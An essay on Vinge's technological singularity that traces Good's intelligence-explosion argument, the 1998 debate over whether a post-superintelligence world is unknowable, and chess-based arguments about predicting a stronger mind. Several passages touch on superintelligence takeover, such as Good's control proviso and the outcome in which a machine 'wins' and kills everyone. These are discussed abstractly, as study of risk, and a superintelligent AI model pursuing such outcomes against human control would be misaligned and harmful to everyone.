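# Predicting the World After Superintelligence

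## Vinge's claim and the 1998 debate over it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future event in which technology produces minds more capable than human ones, and those minds take over the work of inventing. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, introduced the name in the early 1980s. He argued that people living before such minds exist cannot know what kind of world those minds will make.

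Vinge's claim has a strong and a weak version. The strong opacity claim is that nobody can know anything useful in advance about the world after superintelligence, meaning a mind, or system of minds, that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. The weak opacity claim is that this world is harder to foresee than past futures were, in kind as well as degree. If the strong claim is true, forecasting past that point is wasted effort, and planning for it may be too. If only the weak claim is true, forecasting is hard but can still be useful. Vinge's best-known statements read like the strong claim. When critics pressed him in 1998, he defended the weak one but admitted that he was still drawn to the strong one.

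### Good's argument and von Neumann's word

Vinge built on an older argument by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine would design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, also quotes this proviso. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000.

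But a better designer leads to an explosion only if each round of improvement yields enough to bring on the next. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who expects the explosion, compares the process to a chain of nuclear fissions, because each improvement has to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Below that threshold, the chain dies out and progress gets only a boost. Good's argument concerns speed and power, and has no premise about what people can foresee. He made a large prediction himself, opening his paper by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early.

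The word *singularity* came from a different source. In *John von Neumann*, a memorial article, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making in human life. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history, "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue." Ulam was paraphrasing, so we can't be certain which of the two men chose the word.

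Both were mathematicians, and in mathematics an essential singularity is a point near which a function settles towards no value, not even infinity. The standard example is e^(1/z) at z = 0. Inside any circle around that point, however small, the function comes as close as you like to every complex number. It is not known whether either man had this technical sense in mind, but it suits a claim about failed prediction better than a curve shooting upwards does.

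Vinge took von Neumann's remark as a precedent but thought it was about ordinary technical progress. Vinge considered the creation of a mind smarter than ours to be the essential thing. Without it, he wrote, we would get a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed.

### The column, the black hole and the essay

Vinge recalled first using the term "technological singularity" at a scientific panel in 1982. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints that recollection, from a 2001 interview, along with a passage from his short column in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. In the column, Vinge predicted that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole." As evidence, he said that science-fiction writers like himself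 could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. To set a story more than a century ahead, they needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

When a sufficiently massive star collapses, its gravity becomes so strong that nothing, not even light, can escape from the region around it. Physicists call the boundary of that region the event horizon. At the centre, general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity) yields a singularity, where density grows without limit and the equations stop giving usable answers. *The Singularity* (Brand, 1999), an essay on why the metaphor caught on, quotes Stephen Hawking's description of a singularity as a place where the laws of science and our ability to predict both break down.

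An event horizon hides what is inside it from people outside, however good their theory is, whereas a singularity is a place where the theory itself fails. Vinge's column refers to the centre of the black hole, but Brand and Yudkowsky both describe his idea in terms of the horizon, and the popular version mixes the two. Even a real horizon does not hide everything, since astronomers can work out a black hole's mass and spin from the behaviour of the matter outside it. So even taken at face value, the metaphor allows us to know a few broad facts about what lies beyond.

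Ten years after the column, in March 1993, Vinge gave the full argument at a NASA symposium. He listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend on hardware, which had improved so steadily that he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

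Vinge then argued by analogy that the change would be fast. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, with the world acting as its own simulator. Humans can run what-ifs in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that run such simulations even faster would make the new era as different from our past as we are from the lower animals. The change might come "in the blink of an eye", and it would throw away all the human rules.

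The phrase "opaque wall across the future" in this essay describes what writers of technically careful science fiction had come to feel. Their most diligent extrapolations ended in "the unknowable", and soon. This is weaker evidence against prediction than it sounds, because a novelist needs characters, motives and the texture of daily life, while a forecaster needs much less. A future can be impossible to write a good novel about and still permit some true statements. Vinge was blunter in 1995, when he told *Wired* that he called the event a singularity because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point," according to a collection of predictions at Elon University.

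Yet the 1993 essay makes many claims about the world beyond that point. Vinge separated "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different order. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He said our best guesses about the later world would come from thinking about the strong kind. He predicted that posthuman society would have plenty of uses for minds of merely human level, some of them as components of larger ones, and he named human extinction as one possibility. He also held that we are free to set initial conditions, even if the right nudge isn't clear. Several of his critics noticed that these claims are inconsistent with complete unknowability.

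### What people mean by "singularity"

Part of the trouble is that the word stands for several ideas. By 1998, the Swedish researcher and futurist Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had each drawn up a list to separate them, and Yudkowsky did the same in 2007. The lists match up roughly as follows.

| Idea | Sandberg, 1998 | Bostrom, 1998 | Yudkowsky, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical change becomes extremely fast | (none) | Verticality | Accelerating Change |
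| Minds greater than ours appear | Transcension | Superintelligence | Intelligence Explosion |
| Prediction fails | Prediction horizon | Unpredictability | Event Horizon |
| Progress peaks and begins to slow | Inflection point | (none) | (none) |

The match is loose in places. Sandberg's transcension, in which people become something completely different through augmentation or by moving their minds into machines, already includes unknowability, which is why he thought it the most dangerous of his three. Bostrom believed that Vinge held all three claims in his column, but couldn't tell whether all three were part of the definition. If superintelligence arrived and technology advanced rapidly, but people turned out to have predicted the result fairly well, would that be a singularity? Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people didn't talk past each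 other.

Yudkowsky split each of his three schools into a core claim and a strong claim. For the Event Horizon, which he credits to Vinge, the core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, so a technology that improves on brains will make the future different in kind. The strong claim is that you'd have to be as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another, while the three strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending the historical trend in computing power to 2099 to predict what machines will do then contradicts the strong Event Horizon, which rules out such predictions. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion, on which progress would by then have far outpaced the old trend. The same conflict arises when a writer cites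 both Ray Kurzweil's smooth curves and Vinge's claim that the future is unpredictable.

The longest list is a later one. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings, gathered them into three main groups (accelerating change, prediction horizon, and intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence), and noted that even Vinge's 1993 essay uses several of them. One of the nine is "infinite progress", a meaning that misleads many newcomers, and a simple growth model shows where it comes from. Let X be the stock of knowledge, and suppose that it grows at the rate

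dX/dt = g·X^φ

where g is a positive constant and φ (phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ = 1, growth is exponential: fast, but finite at every date. If φ is greater than 1, X reaches infinity at a definite date. Take φ = 2, g = 0.1 and a starting stock of 1. The solution is X = 1/(1 − 0.1t), which gives 2 at year 5, 10 at year 9, 100 at year 9.9, and no finite value at year 10.

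Sandberg says that few people, if any, think infinite progress is plausible. He still finds such models useful, because a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date can describe growth well until something the model omits takes over. The date may then mark a change of regime.

In his 1998 replies, Vinge told three commentators that he had never meant the singularity to be literally infinite, and he conceded that the suggestion of infinity was probably the label's greatest weakness. He had wanted the metaphor to convey a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and something more complicated has to replace it. This is a modest claim, because models often fail, and forecasters don't usually conclude from this that no other model could work.

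### The exchange of 1998

By the late 1990s futurists often discussed the singularity, but the economist Robin Hanson thought their conversations were too wide-ranging to examine anything critically. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept in particular. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. Then, from 6 to 20 September 1998, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of overcoming human limits through technology. The thirteen included Bostrom, Sandberg, Yudkowsky, Hanson himself, the physicist Michael Nielsen and the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin. Good was invited but did not comment. Few of those who commented found the whole subject silly.

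Vinge remarked that in his earlier conversations, people had usually objected that nobody could build a machine with a human-equivalent mind. In the 1998 debate, most commentators did not raise that objection. The claim they disputed most often was that the world after superintelligence is unknowable.

Hanson accepted that new kinds of mind would make the future harder to predict, but he thought predictions would become gradually less reliable with distance, as they always have, rather than impossible beyond some point. He rejected Vinge's comparison of humans facing posthumans with goldfish facing humans, because people, unlike goldfish, can reason abstractly about minds. Bostrom pointed out that the strong claim asserts both that we know little about the world after superintelligence and that such knowledge is impossible to obtain. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to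 steer events, because they would have no idea what any action would lead to. He also made some predictions based on physics and economic rationality. Nielsen similarly argued that the laws of physics rule out some futures, whoever is in charge.

Several of them also objected to the word's effect on people. Sandberg complained that people would end discussions by announcing that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity, much as a believer might end one by invoking the will of God. Hanson called "unknowable" a mental block for a great many smart people. He said some of Vinge's fans even rebuked others for attempting analysis, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. The following year, Brand described a related effect, in which people who treat the coming decades as unknowable start to glorify speed and to see what they'd once have called reckless as "swift and decisive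 action".

Yudkowsky, then at his most enthusiastic, held that our ordinary assumptions come from evolution, everyday physics and conflicts among mortals, and that none of these would survive. He answered the question of what life would be like afterwards with "Mu", the Zen reply that rejects a question. Benford disagreed, and expected most of humanity to take no part and barely notice.

### Vinge's concession

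Vinge reduced his position to two points. The first is that superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for another few years. The second is that its existence would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He called these two points together the mild form of the claim and thought it still very credible. The second point is roughly the weak opacity claim.

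Vinge didn't drop the strong form altogether. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in a general way, if slowly. He said his intuition still favoured the strong version, but that a "more level-headed view" had come to seem increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. He was moved partly by the idea of a superhuman whose self-aware part is no deeper than ours, which people could imagine at least in outline. Most of what goes on in a human head is already unconscious, and a much larger mind might work the same way, with a decision-maker at the top that looks fairly human and an enormous unconscious organisation below it that supplies superb intuitions.

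Vinge partly agreed with Hanson about the mental block. He replied that he liked to speculate about superhumans, and that doing so would be a matter of life and death if the transition came slowly enough. He attached his 1996 scenario, in which billions of linked machines, many of them superhuman, merge and split as their tasks demand, and the losers of a competition keep taking part with their knowledge intact. He modelled it on bacteria, which swap genes across types, and on business corporations.

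His critics took the concession as real. On 7 September, Hanson (1998) wrote in *Singularity* that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and that it was hard to object much to the new wording. He now thought the real disagreement was about time. Most thoughtful people would grant that our descendants might become unimaginable to us over a billion years, but Vinge was suggesting that this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

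Hanson read Vinge's argument as a claim that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of economic growth. In the list posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney replied that simulation tools might be too primitive to matter below some threshold. Hanson answered that even if total computing power did determine the rate of progress, a doubling every two years or so might not be enough for Vinge's scenario. The speed of the transition affects opacity because people could correct their forecasts during a transition that took decades, but not during one that took a weekend.

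Vinge did not really argue the point. In a message of 16 September, included among the posts by Finney and colleagues, he repeated his two theses and said that they left the form of the posthuman world entirely unspecified. He thought the most likely outcome was a very abrupt takeoff from many small networked machines, and the second most likely was no singularity at all, because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Hanson gave up ("O.K. Uncle") and complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

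That is a little unfair, because "qualitatively less understandable" does say more than "big changes". It implies that the future will be hard to understand in more than the usual way. But nobody in the exchange, including Vinge, explained how to tell a difference in kind from a large difference in degree, and without such a test the weak claim is hard to refute and hard to use. The strong claim fared worse, because its originator was invited to defend it before a sympathetic audience and could offer only intuition and analogy.

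He kept to the milder wording afterwards. In a talk to software engineers, Vinge (2005) said that what follows a singularity is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than earlier technological advances, and repeated that nothing has to become infinite. He advised the engineers to distrust any single grand projection, work out several credible scenarios, and watch for symptoms of each. The singularity was one of the four scenarios he gave them.

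Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 is still open, and AI companies now describe early versions of Good's loop as part of their ordinary work. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic (June 2026) said that its Claude models had written over 80% of the code it merged in May. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (September 2026) gave March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. These are the companies' accounts of their own products. When Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set AI agents to work on the questions behind unpublished papers, the original authors rejected both results.

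## What it means for a future to be unpredictable

The 1998 argument over whether people can predict a world after superintelligence depends on what counts as a prediction. In his commentary on Vinge, Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and defined prediction as assigning unequal probabilities to the possible futures. He pointed out that few of the things people try to predict are as nearly certain as tomorrow's sunrise. His example was the American presidential election between Bill Clinton and Bob Dole. Nobody could be sure of the result, but the evidence justified a very high probability that Clinton would win, so the result was partly predictable.

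### Measuring a prediction

Nielsen's definition makes predictability a matter of degree, and entropy gives a way to measure it. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, introduced this measure in 1948. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and its unit is the bit. Eight equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 3 bits, which is also the number of yes-or-no questions you need to ask to find out which one happened. If evidence rules out four of the eight, 2 bits remain, so the evidence has removed 1 bit. A single yes-or-no question starts at 1 bit if both answers are equally likely. A 90/10 judgement leaves about 0.47 bits, so it removes about 0.53, while a 60/40 judgement removes only 0.03.

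On this measure, the strong opacity claim is that present evidence removes zero bits of uncertainty on any question about the world after superintelligence. One of its defenders, Clemmensen (1998), used almost this language in *Re: The Singularity*, part of a July 1998 thread on the Extropians list, writing of "our uniform probability distribution" over the futures that physics allows.

But nobody can have zero bits on every question at once, because complete ignorance about some questions commits you to opinions about others. For example, a thousand years after superintelligence, civilisation could be using less energy than today, between one and a thousand times as much, or more than that. If you have zero bits on whether the answer falls in a particular range, you have to give that range 50%. Doing this for all three ranges gives a total of 150%, but the total has to be 100% because the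 answer falls in exactly one of them.

Spreading the probability evenly doesn't solve this, because there is more than one way to do it, and different ways can give different forecasts. Suppose that energy use will end up between one and a million times today's level. If every multiple in that range is equally likely, energy use is almost certain (99.9%) to exceed a thousand times today's level. If each tenfold range (1 to 10 times, 10 to 100 times, and so on) is equally likely, the chance is 50%.

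Clemmensen had already given a better version of his position. He first wrote that it was impossible to assign a probability to any action of a superintelligence that physics permits. Hanson said this seemed clearly false, and Clemmensen agreed, since he could pick any number between 0 and 1. He meant that he could think of no reasonable way to defend any particular choice. He listed seven motives a superintelligence might have, from wanting to become more intelligent quickly to wanting to die, and asked how anyone could weigh them against one another. He also wondered whether human concepts such as motive would apply to it at all. This version is coherent, but a good argument for any one forecast would refute it.

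Entropy measures how confident a forecaster is, and confident forecasters can be wrong. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the example of Castle Bravo, the 1954 American thermonuclear test, whose designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. We can score each judgement by the bits it gains or loses against a fifty-fifty guess. Saying 90% gains 0.85 bits when the forecaster is right and loses 2.32 when they are wrong. The average gain is 0.53 bits if the things a forecaster calls 90% likely happen nine times in ten, but a forecaster who says 90% and is right less than about 73% of the time would have done better to say 50%.

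Hanson cared about accuracy in this sense. In the July thread he asked whether his forecasts about 2098 were, on average, no better than those an ancestor of his could have made in 1898. Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, answered "Essentially, yes", assuming that the singularity came before 2098. Hanson replied that a better forecaster only has to put a higher probability on what turns out to be the right answer, and doesn't need to safely exclude anything. He proposed six test questions about the ancestor's descendants in 2098, including their number, weight, lifespan and religion. Because we now recognise more possibilities, a modern forecaster might spread the probability more widely than the ancestor did and still put more of it on the truth.

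Hanson added that any difference between the two sets of probabilities should make his own forecasts better, assuming he was rational. This is true on average if he knows everything his ancestor knew and more, but he won't necessarily forecast better on any given question. Clemmensen conceded the point but thought it deserved little credit. He imagined Mark Twain forecasting in 1898 and taking a human future for granted. If the superintelligence happened to be a Twain fan, it might bring about Twain's vision, and Twain would have been right by accident.

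Leitl (1998) doubted that "distance", "death" or "religion" would still mean anything by then, and said that Hanson's gain in accuracy had no practical use. The first objection is more serious, because a question whose terms no longer apply has no right answer. But a forecaster can treat "the question no longer makes sense" as one more possible outcome and give it a probability. Forecasters can also choose terms less likely to go out of date, such as energy rather than religion.

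### Five kinds of forecast about energy

How predictable energy use is, a thousand years after superintelligence, depends on what exactly we want to know about it. We might want to foresee a particular event, such as someone finishing a shell of solar collectors around the Sun in the year 612 of the new era. A forecast like this depends on every step that comes before it, and the probability has to be spread over so many dates and so many alternatives that none of them gets much. Here the strong claim is close to right. (You could confidently predict that this exact event won't happen in that exact year, but nobody needed to know that.)

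An aggregate, such as the total energy used in the thousandth year, is often easier to predict than the events that make it up. In the July thread, Nielsen (1998) compared this with the relation between thermodynamics and mechanics. Physicists can't follow each molecule in a gas, but they can state general principles that the gas obeys. Such averages are reliable when many separate motions or decisions go into them. If one mind makes all the decisions, nothing averages out, and the total depends on what it wants. The outcomes on Clemmensen's list could have very different totals. A superintelligence that turned the solar system into a computer might use most of the Sun's output, which is about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, or roughly 20 trillion times what people use now. One that destroyed itself and humanity would use nothing. If a superintelligence decided that humanity was wonderful as it is and went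 into hiding, the total might stay near today's.

An upper bound is the most secure of the five kinds because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If nothing travels faster than light, then after a thousand years nothing that set out from Earth can be more than a thousand light years away, and civilisation can't use more energy than a sphere of that radius contains. But the bound leaves open almost everything we'd like to know, since an empty planet and a solar system made of computers both fall far below it.

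An end-state forecast predicts an eventual outcome, but not when or how it will come about. A page on the event horizon thesis at LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, argues that if we can predict a superintelligence's goals, we can predict that it will probably achieve them, even if we don't know how. A mind that wanted as much computation as possible would presumably end up capturing most of the energy within its reach. This could take a thousand years or a million, so we might learn little from the forecast about the world a thousand years from now. The forecast is also only as reliable as our knowledge of the goal.

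Finally, a conditional forecast is a prediction of what happens if a stated condition holds. Nielsen used conditional probabilities in his 2011 essay *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, where he wrote the probability of a singularity within a hundred years as a chain:

p(C) = p(C|B) · p(B|A) · p(A)

Here A is human-level artificial intelligence within a hundred years, C is the singularity, and B is a step between them. Two people who disagree widely about p(C) can use the chain to find which link they disagree about.

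Conditional forecasts can be informative even when the overall forecast tells us almost nothing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that energy use has a 95% chance of passing a thousand times today's level if many agents compete for resources and a 30% chance if they don't, and that we think competition is as likely as not. The overall probability is then 62.5%, which removes less than 0.05 bits of uncertainty compared with a 50% forecast. If we knew there would be competition, the forecast would remove 0.71 bits. So people can know almost nothing about future energy use and still know a good deal about what it depends on.

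### Unknown and unknowable

Present ignorance isn't enough to support the strong claim, because people can often find out what they don't yet know. Hanson told Clemmensen that he probably couldn't think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, but that other people had. Clemmensen answered that he could look up the temperature or ask an expert, and then check the result from first principles. No literature existed on what motivates superintelligences, and he doubted that he could check it if it did.

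Hanson replied that knowing nothing about a subject now is a poor reason not to study it. He also argued that people do not sort their knowledge by the year it applies to. The best experts on banking already know things that bear on banking after the singularity, even without a textbook on it. The banking example assumes that something like banking will still exist, which Leitl denied. But Hanson's general point holds, since Clemmensen had shown only that no such literature existed yet.

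Nielsen's commentary describes a limit on all future technology that physicists could have worked out decades before anyone did. In 1982, two groups of researchers noticed that quantum mechanics forbids any machine that copies unknown quantum states. They used only elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s.

We may be unable to follow some processes in practice, though, even when we can predict their results. In the July thread Nielsen gave the example of Peter Shor's method for factoring large numbers on a quantum computer. Experts believe that ordinary computers and human brains cannot efficiently follow its operations in detail. But Shor devised the method and proved that it works, so we can predict that a large enough quantum computer would find the factors, and we can check them by multiplication.

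### Foreseeing without understanding

Bostrom drew a related distinction in his 1998 commentary. If we knew that the universe would be arranged to contain as much pleasure as possible, we would know something important about the future, but we might not be able to work out what physical structure would produce the most pleasure. Even if we could, we would have no idea what the "hyper-blissful" experiences in it felt like. Bostrom accepted that posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us in this sense as we are to goldfish, but he denied that this would stop us from usefully predicting much of their behaviour.

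Hal Finney went further and argued that a creature can predict another without understanding it. In one post, he considered the comparison of humans facing posthumans to insects facing humans. A butterfly has no concept of a person, but it flees from large animals, which is often the right response when a person approaches. Lice and cockroaches do well living alongside us. These insects' built-in models of the world get a few things about humans roughly right. Finney concluded that we might likewise predict some simple things about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

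The comparison is less reassuring given how insects got these models. Natural selection built them over many generations by killing the insects that reacted wrongly, and even so, a butterfly's model doesn't account for pesticide. We have no such history with superintelligence, so we would have to reach our simple conclusions by reasoning.

We can also understand something without being able to predict it, as Nielsen remarked when he doubted that anyone could say much about future social and political institutions. For example, we understand how a roulette wheel works but cannot predict where the ball will land.

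### Fog or wall

Vinge described the limit on foresight as a wall, but Hanson wrote in his commentary that our vision "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual."

Hanson made the difference between the fog and the wall precise in the July thread. In the fog, a prediction made at time A about a later time B gets harder as the gap between A and B grows, whatever the dates are. The wall requires a special time S, such that any prediction made before S about a time after S is harder than the distance alone explains. The strong claim is that the number of bits of uncertainty that evidence removes falls to zero at S, and the weak claim is that it drops sharply but not to zero. Vinge's milder wording implies such a drop without giving its size.

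Hanson said he saw no such cliff, because what we know about the future improves gradually. We know more about 2098 than people did in 1898, and will probably know more still in ten years. But even a cliff would look like a gradual decline from today, because we don't know when superintelligence will arrive. Suppose it is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2030 to 2059, and that forecasts are good up to its arrival and worthless after it. A forecast about the start of 2035 then has a one in six chance of being worthless, one about the start of 2045 has an even chance, and one about 2060 is certain to be worthless.

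To tell the two views apart, we have to measure time from the arrival of superintelligence instead of by calendar date, and compare conditional forecasts for ten years before it with conditional forecasts for ten years after it. If Hanson is right, the later forecasts should be worse only by about as much as an extra twenty years usually makes them. If Vinge is right, they should be much worse than that. Nobody can run this comparison yet, but we can already examine the reasons for expecting a drop in accuracy, which Hanson kept asking for. Leitl said that the range of possible developments "suddenly explodes", and that superhuman minds are incomprehensible by definition. If he could predict what a posthuman would do, he said, it would be no different from a wind-up toy. Hanson answered that there is "a vast region of predictability" between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible. People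 are in that region, and they predict one another all the time. Hanson also asked why we should expect beings that are incomprehensible by definition to exist at all.

### A horizon that moves

Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commentators, disliked the word "singularity" and proposed "Concept Horizon". He wrote that a horizon implies an observer, so it has many possible points of entry and its position is always elusive. He thought most people had already reached theirs. In his view, nobody has an adequate model of how modern civilisation is developing, and a future with more and smarter machines will confuse most people about as much as the present does.

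Bostrom (1997) made a similar point on the same list a year earlier, in *Re: Black Goo*. Clemmensen had defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom replied that this definition made the singularity "observer-moment relative", because it would not occur for anyone who found a way to make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, even if technology was exploding around them. He suggested calling Clemmensen's concept "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the explosion.

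In September 1998 Michael Lorrey, also on the list, extended the idea, arguing that technology will make us more intelligent as we approach the singularity, and so better able to imagine the future. What looks incomprehensible now will look ordinary by the time we reach it, and something further off will look incomprehensible instead. "The singularity is ALWAYS in the future," he wrote. "It will NEVER be reached." He added that some people alive in 1998 would already find internet culture superhumanly incomprehensible.

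den Otter (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*, objected that if the singularity is the emergence of superintelligence, it happens at a fixed date, perhaps thirty years away, whoever is looking. He also rejected the comparison between cultures. People with very different knowledge still belong to one species and share its basic traits, while superintelligences would be like "a completely alien life form." His first objection is partly about words, since Lorrey meant a limit on foresight and den Otter meant an event. Both can exist, and the event can have a date even if the limit keeps moving.

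Vinge replied on 19 September, in a message also among the posts by Finney and colleagues. He agreed that someone who became greater than human would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon. He still preferred "singularity" because "horizon" sounded to him like the technological horizons of the past, which the flexible human mind could accommodate, and he expected a change more like the one from chimpanzee to human. He also thought "horizon" suggested that the same person arrives on the other side. When a four-cell embryo becomes a child, you could say someone has merely enhanced the embryo, but Vinge thought the change too large for the metaphor to fit.

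The moving horizon is therefore a comfort only to people whose minds grow as fast as the world changes, and who still count as the same people afterwards. For someone whose mind stays the same, the horizon would come closer. Nor does the moving horizon help with present decisions, because people have to make them based on what they can foresee today, however far their successors can see.

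## Whether a lesser mind can predict a greater one

People who expect foresight to drop sharply at superintelligence usually give one reason, which is that a lesser mind can't predict a greater one. Yudkowsky illustrated this argument with chess. To know where Deep Blue would move, you must play at Deep Blue's level. (Deep Blue was the IBM computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.)

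### The better player

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Anyone who could foresee every move a player makes could play at least as well as that player.
2. A superintelligence is better than any human at almost everything.
3. So no human can foresee every move that a superintelligence makes.
4. The world after superintelligence depends on those moves.
5. So no human can foresee the world after superintelligence.

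Premise 1 has a short proof. If you always knew where Deep Blue would move, you could play exactly as well as Deep Blue by making the move it would make in your position. The LessWrong page on the event horizon thesis argues more generally that if you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be a superintelligence yourself, and you aren't.

This proof has an exception in principle. Deep Blue ran a fixed program, so a patient person with no talent for chess could work out its moves on paper. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second. At one position a minute, a person would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its search, so the premise still holds for anyone who has to predict a move before it is played.

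We can't foresee every move a stronger chess player will make, but the same is true of equal and weaker players. Two equally good players often choose different good moves, so playing as well as someone doesn't let you foresee everything they do. A grandmaster can't foresee every move of a beginner either, because the beginner's blunders could be almost anything. Nobody can foresee everything another person does, yet we still make useful forecasts about people.

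The argument fails between 3 and 5. Going from unforeseeable moves to an unforeseeable world assumes that you can't predict a world without predicting each move that produces it. Chess is a counterexample, because you can predict that a much stronger player will win without predicting their moves.

### Uncertain moves, near-certain result

Chess organisations measure skill with a rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

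E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal players each expect 0.5. A gap of 200 points gives the stronger player 0.76, and a gap of 400 gives 0.91. At 800 points, roughly the distance from a good club player to a world champion, 10^(−D/400) is 0.01, so E = 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over a hundred games, the champion should drop about one point.

Suppose a club chess player facing a champion can narrow each of the champion's moves down to eight equally likely candidates. That leaves 3 bits of uncertainty per move, or 120 bits over a 40-move game, so the chance of guessing the whole sequence is about one in 10³⁶. Yet the club player's uncertainty about who will win, ignoring draws, is less than 0.1 bits.

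If the champion were replaced by a machine that picked at random from the same eight candidate moves, the club player would be exactly as uncertain about each move as before, but should now expect to win, because random choices will sooner or later give away a piece. The club player knows that the champion chooses moves for where they lead, and a move-by-move list of guesses leaves that out.

Yudkowsky analysed this state of knowledge in two 2008 essays. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he asked what a weak player like him means by believing that Kasparov is better than some lesser grandmaster. He would make the same guesses about both players' moves, so the belief can't be about moves. It is a prediction that when the two play each other, the game will probably end in a position that counts as a win for Kasparov. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, he added that a weak player still knows something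 about the moves. He could be confident that Kasparov would not overlook a move that let him be checkmated on the next turn. He also gave the example of a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city, where he can't predict a single turn but can predict that they will end up at the airport.

Yudkowsky later called this "Vingean uncertainty", after Vinge. As a system becomes more capable than we are, we should become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about where they will lead. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the idea in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example is Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human. They couldn't predict its moves in a game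 against them, but they could easily predict that it would win. They expect the same of machines that steer events in the real world.

In a footnote to their answer, they ask how you can be surer of a chess game's result than of its moves, when everyone knows the rules and the result follows from the moves. They reply that the rules determine a space of possible games too vast for anyone, even Stockfish, to survey in full. A stronger player in effect knows more truths about that space. So if Stockfish makes a move that looks like a mistake, you should usually change your mind about the position, because the move shows that you missed some consequence of the rules.

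### What chess supplies for free

All these examples depend on knowing the goal. The rules of chess give every player the same one, and the passenger has told the friend where to drive. We don't have the same knowledge of a superintelligence's goals. Clemmensen raised this problem in July 1998, when Hanson offered one of his own papers as an example of mathematical predictions about behaviour after the singularity. Clemmensen found the paper well reasoned but objected that it started from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about how the superintelligence would be built and what would motivate it.

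Chess also has only three possible results, so a forecaster doesn't have to think up the outcomes. The players start with equal pieces, which matters because skill can't make up for every handicap. A player with only a king cannot win, and will lose to an opponent who has a king and queen and knows how to give checkmate with them. Some games leave almost no room for skill. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can force a draw against any opponent. The real world offers far more strategies than noughts and crosses, which is a reason to expect greater intelligence to matter a lot, but how much it matters also depends on the resources it starts with.

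Ratings are also a record of past results. We trust the figure of 0.99 because players have tested the formula over many thousands of games, and we know that Stockfish is strong because it keeps winning. We have no such record for superintelligence. Chess also has only two sides, and whatever one gains the other loses. That need not be true of a world with many people and perhaps many machines, whose aims partly overlap. Even "the machine wins" could mean that it ends up richer than we are or that it kills everyone.

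To use the chess argument, we would first have to find out the machine's goal. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for the 2023 AI Worldviews Contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, deny that this is any easier than predicting what the machine will do. Their example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. We can know that its next move will bring it closer to winning without knowing what the move will be. But they ask what it means for a system to have a utility function (a score for how much it values each outcome), and they find problems with every answer.

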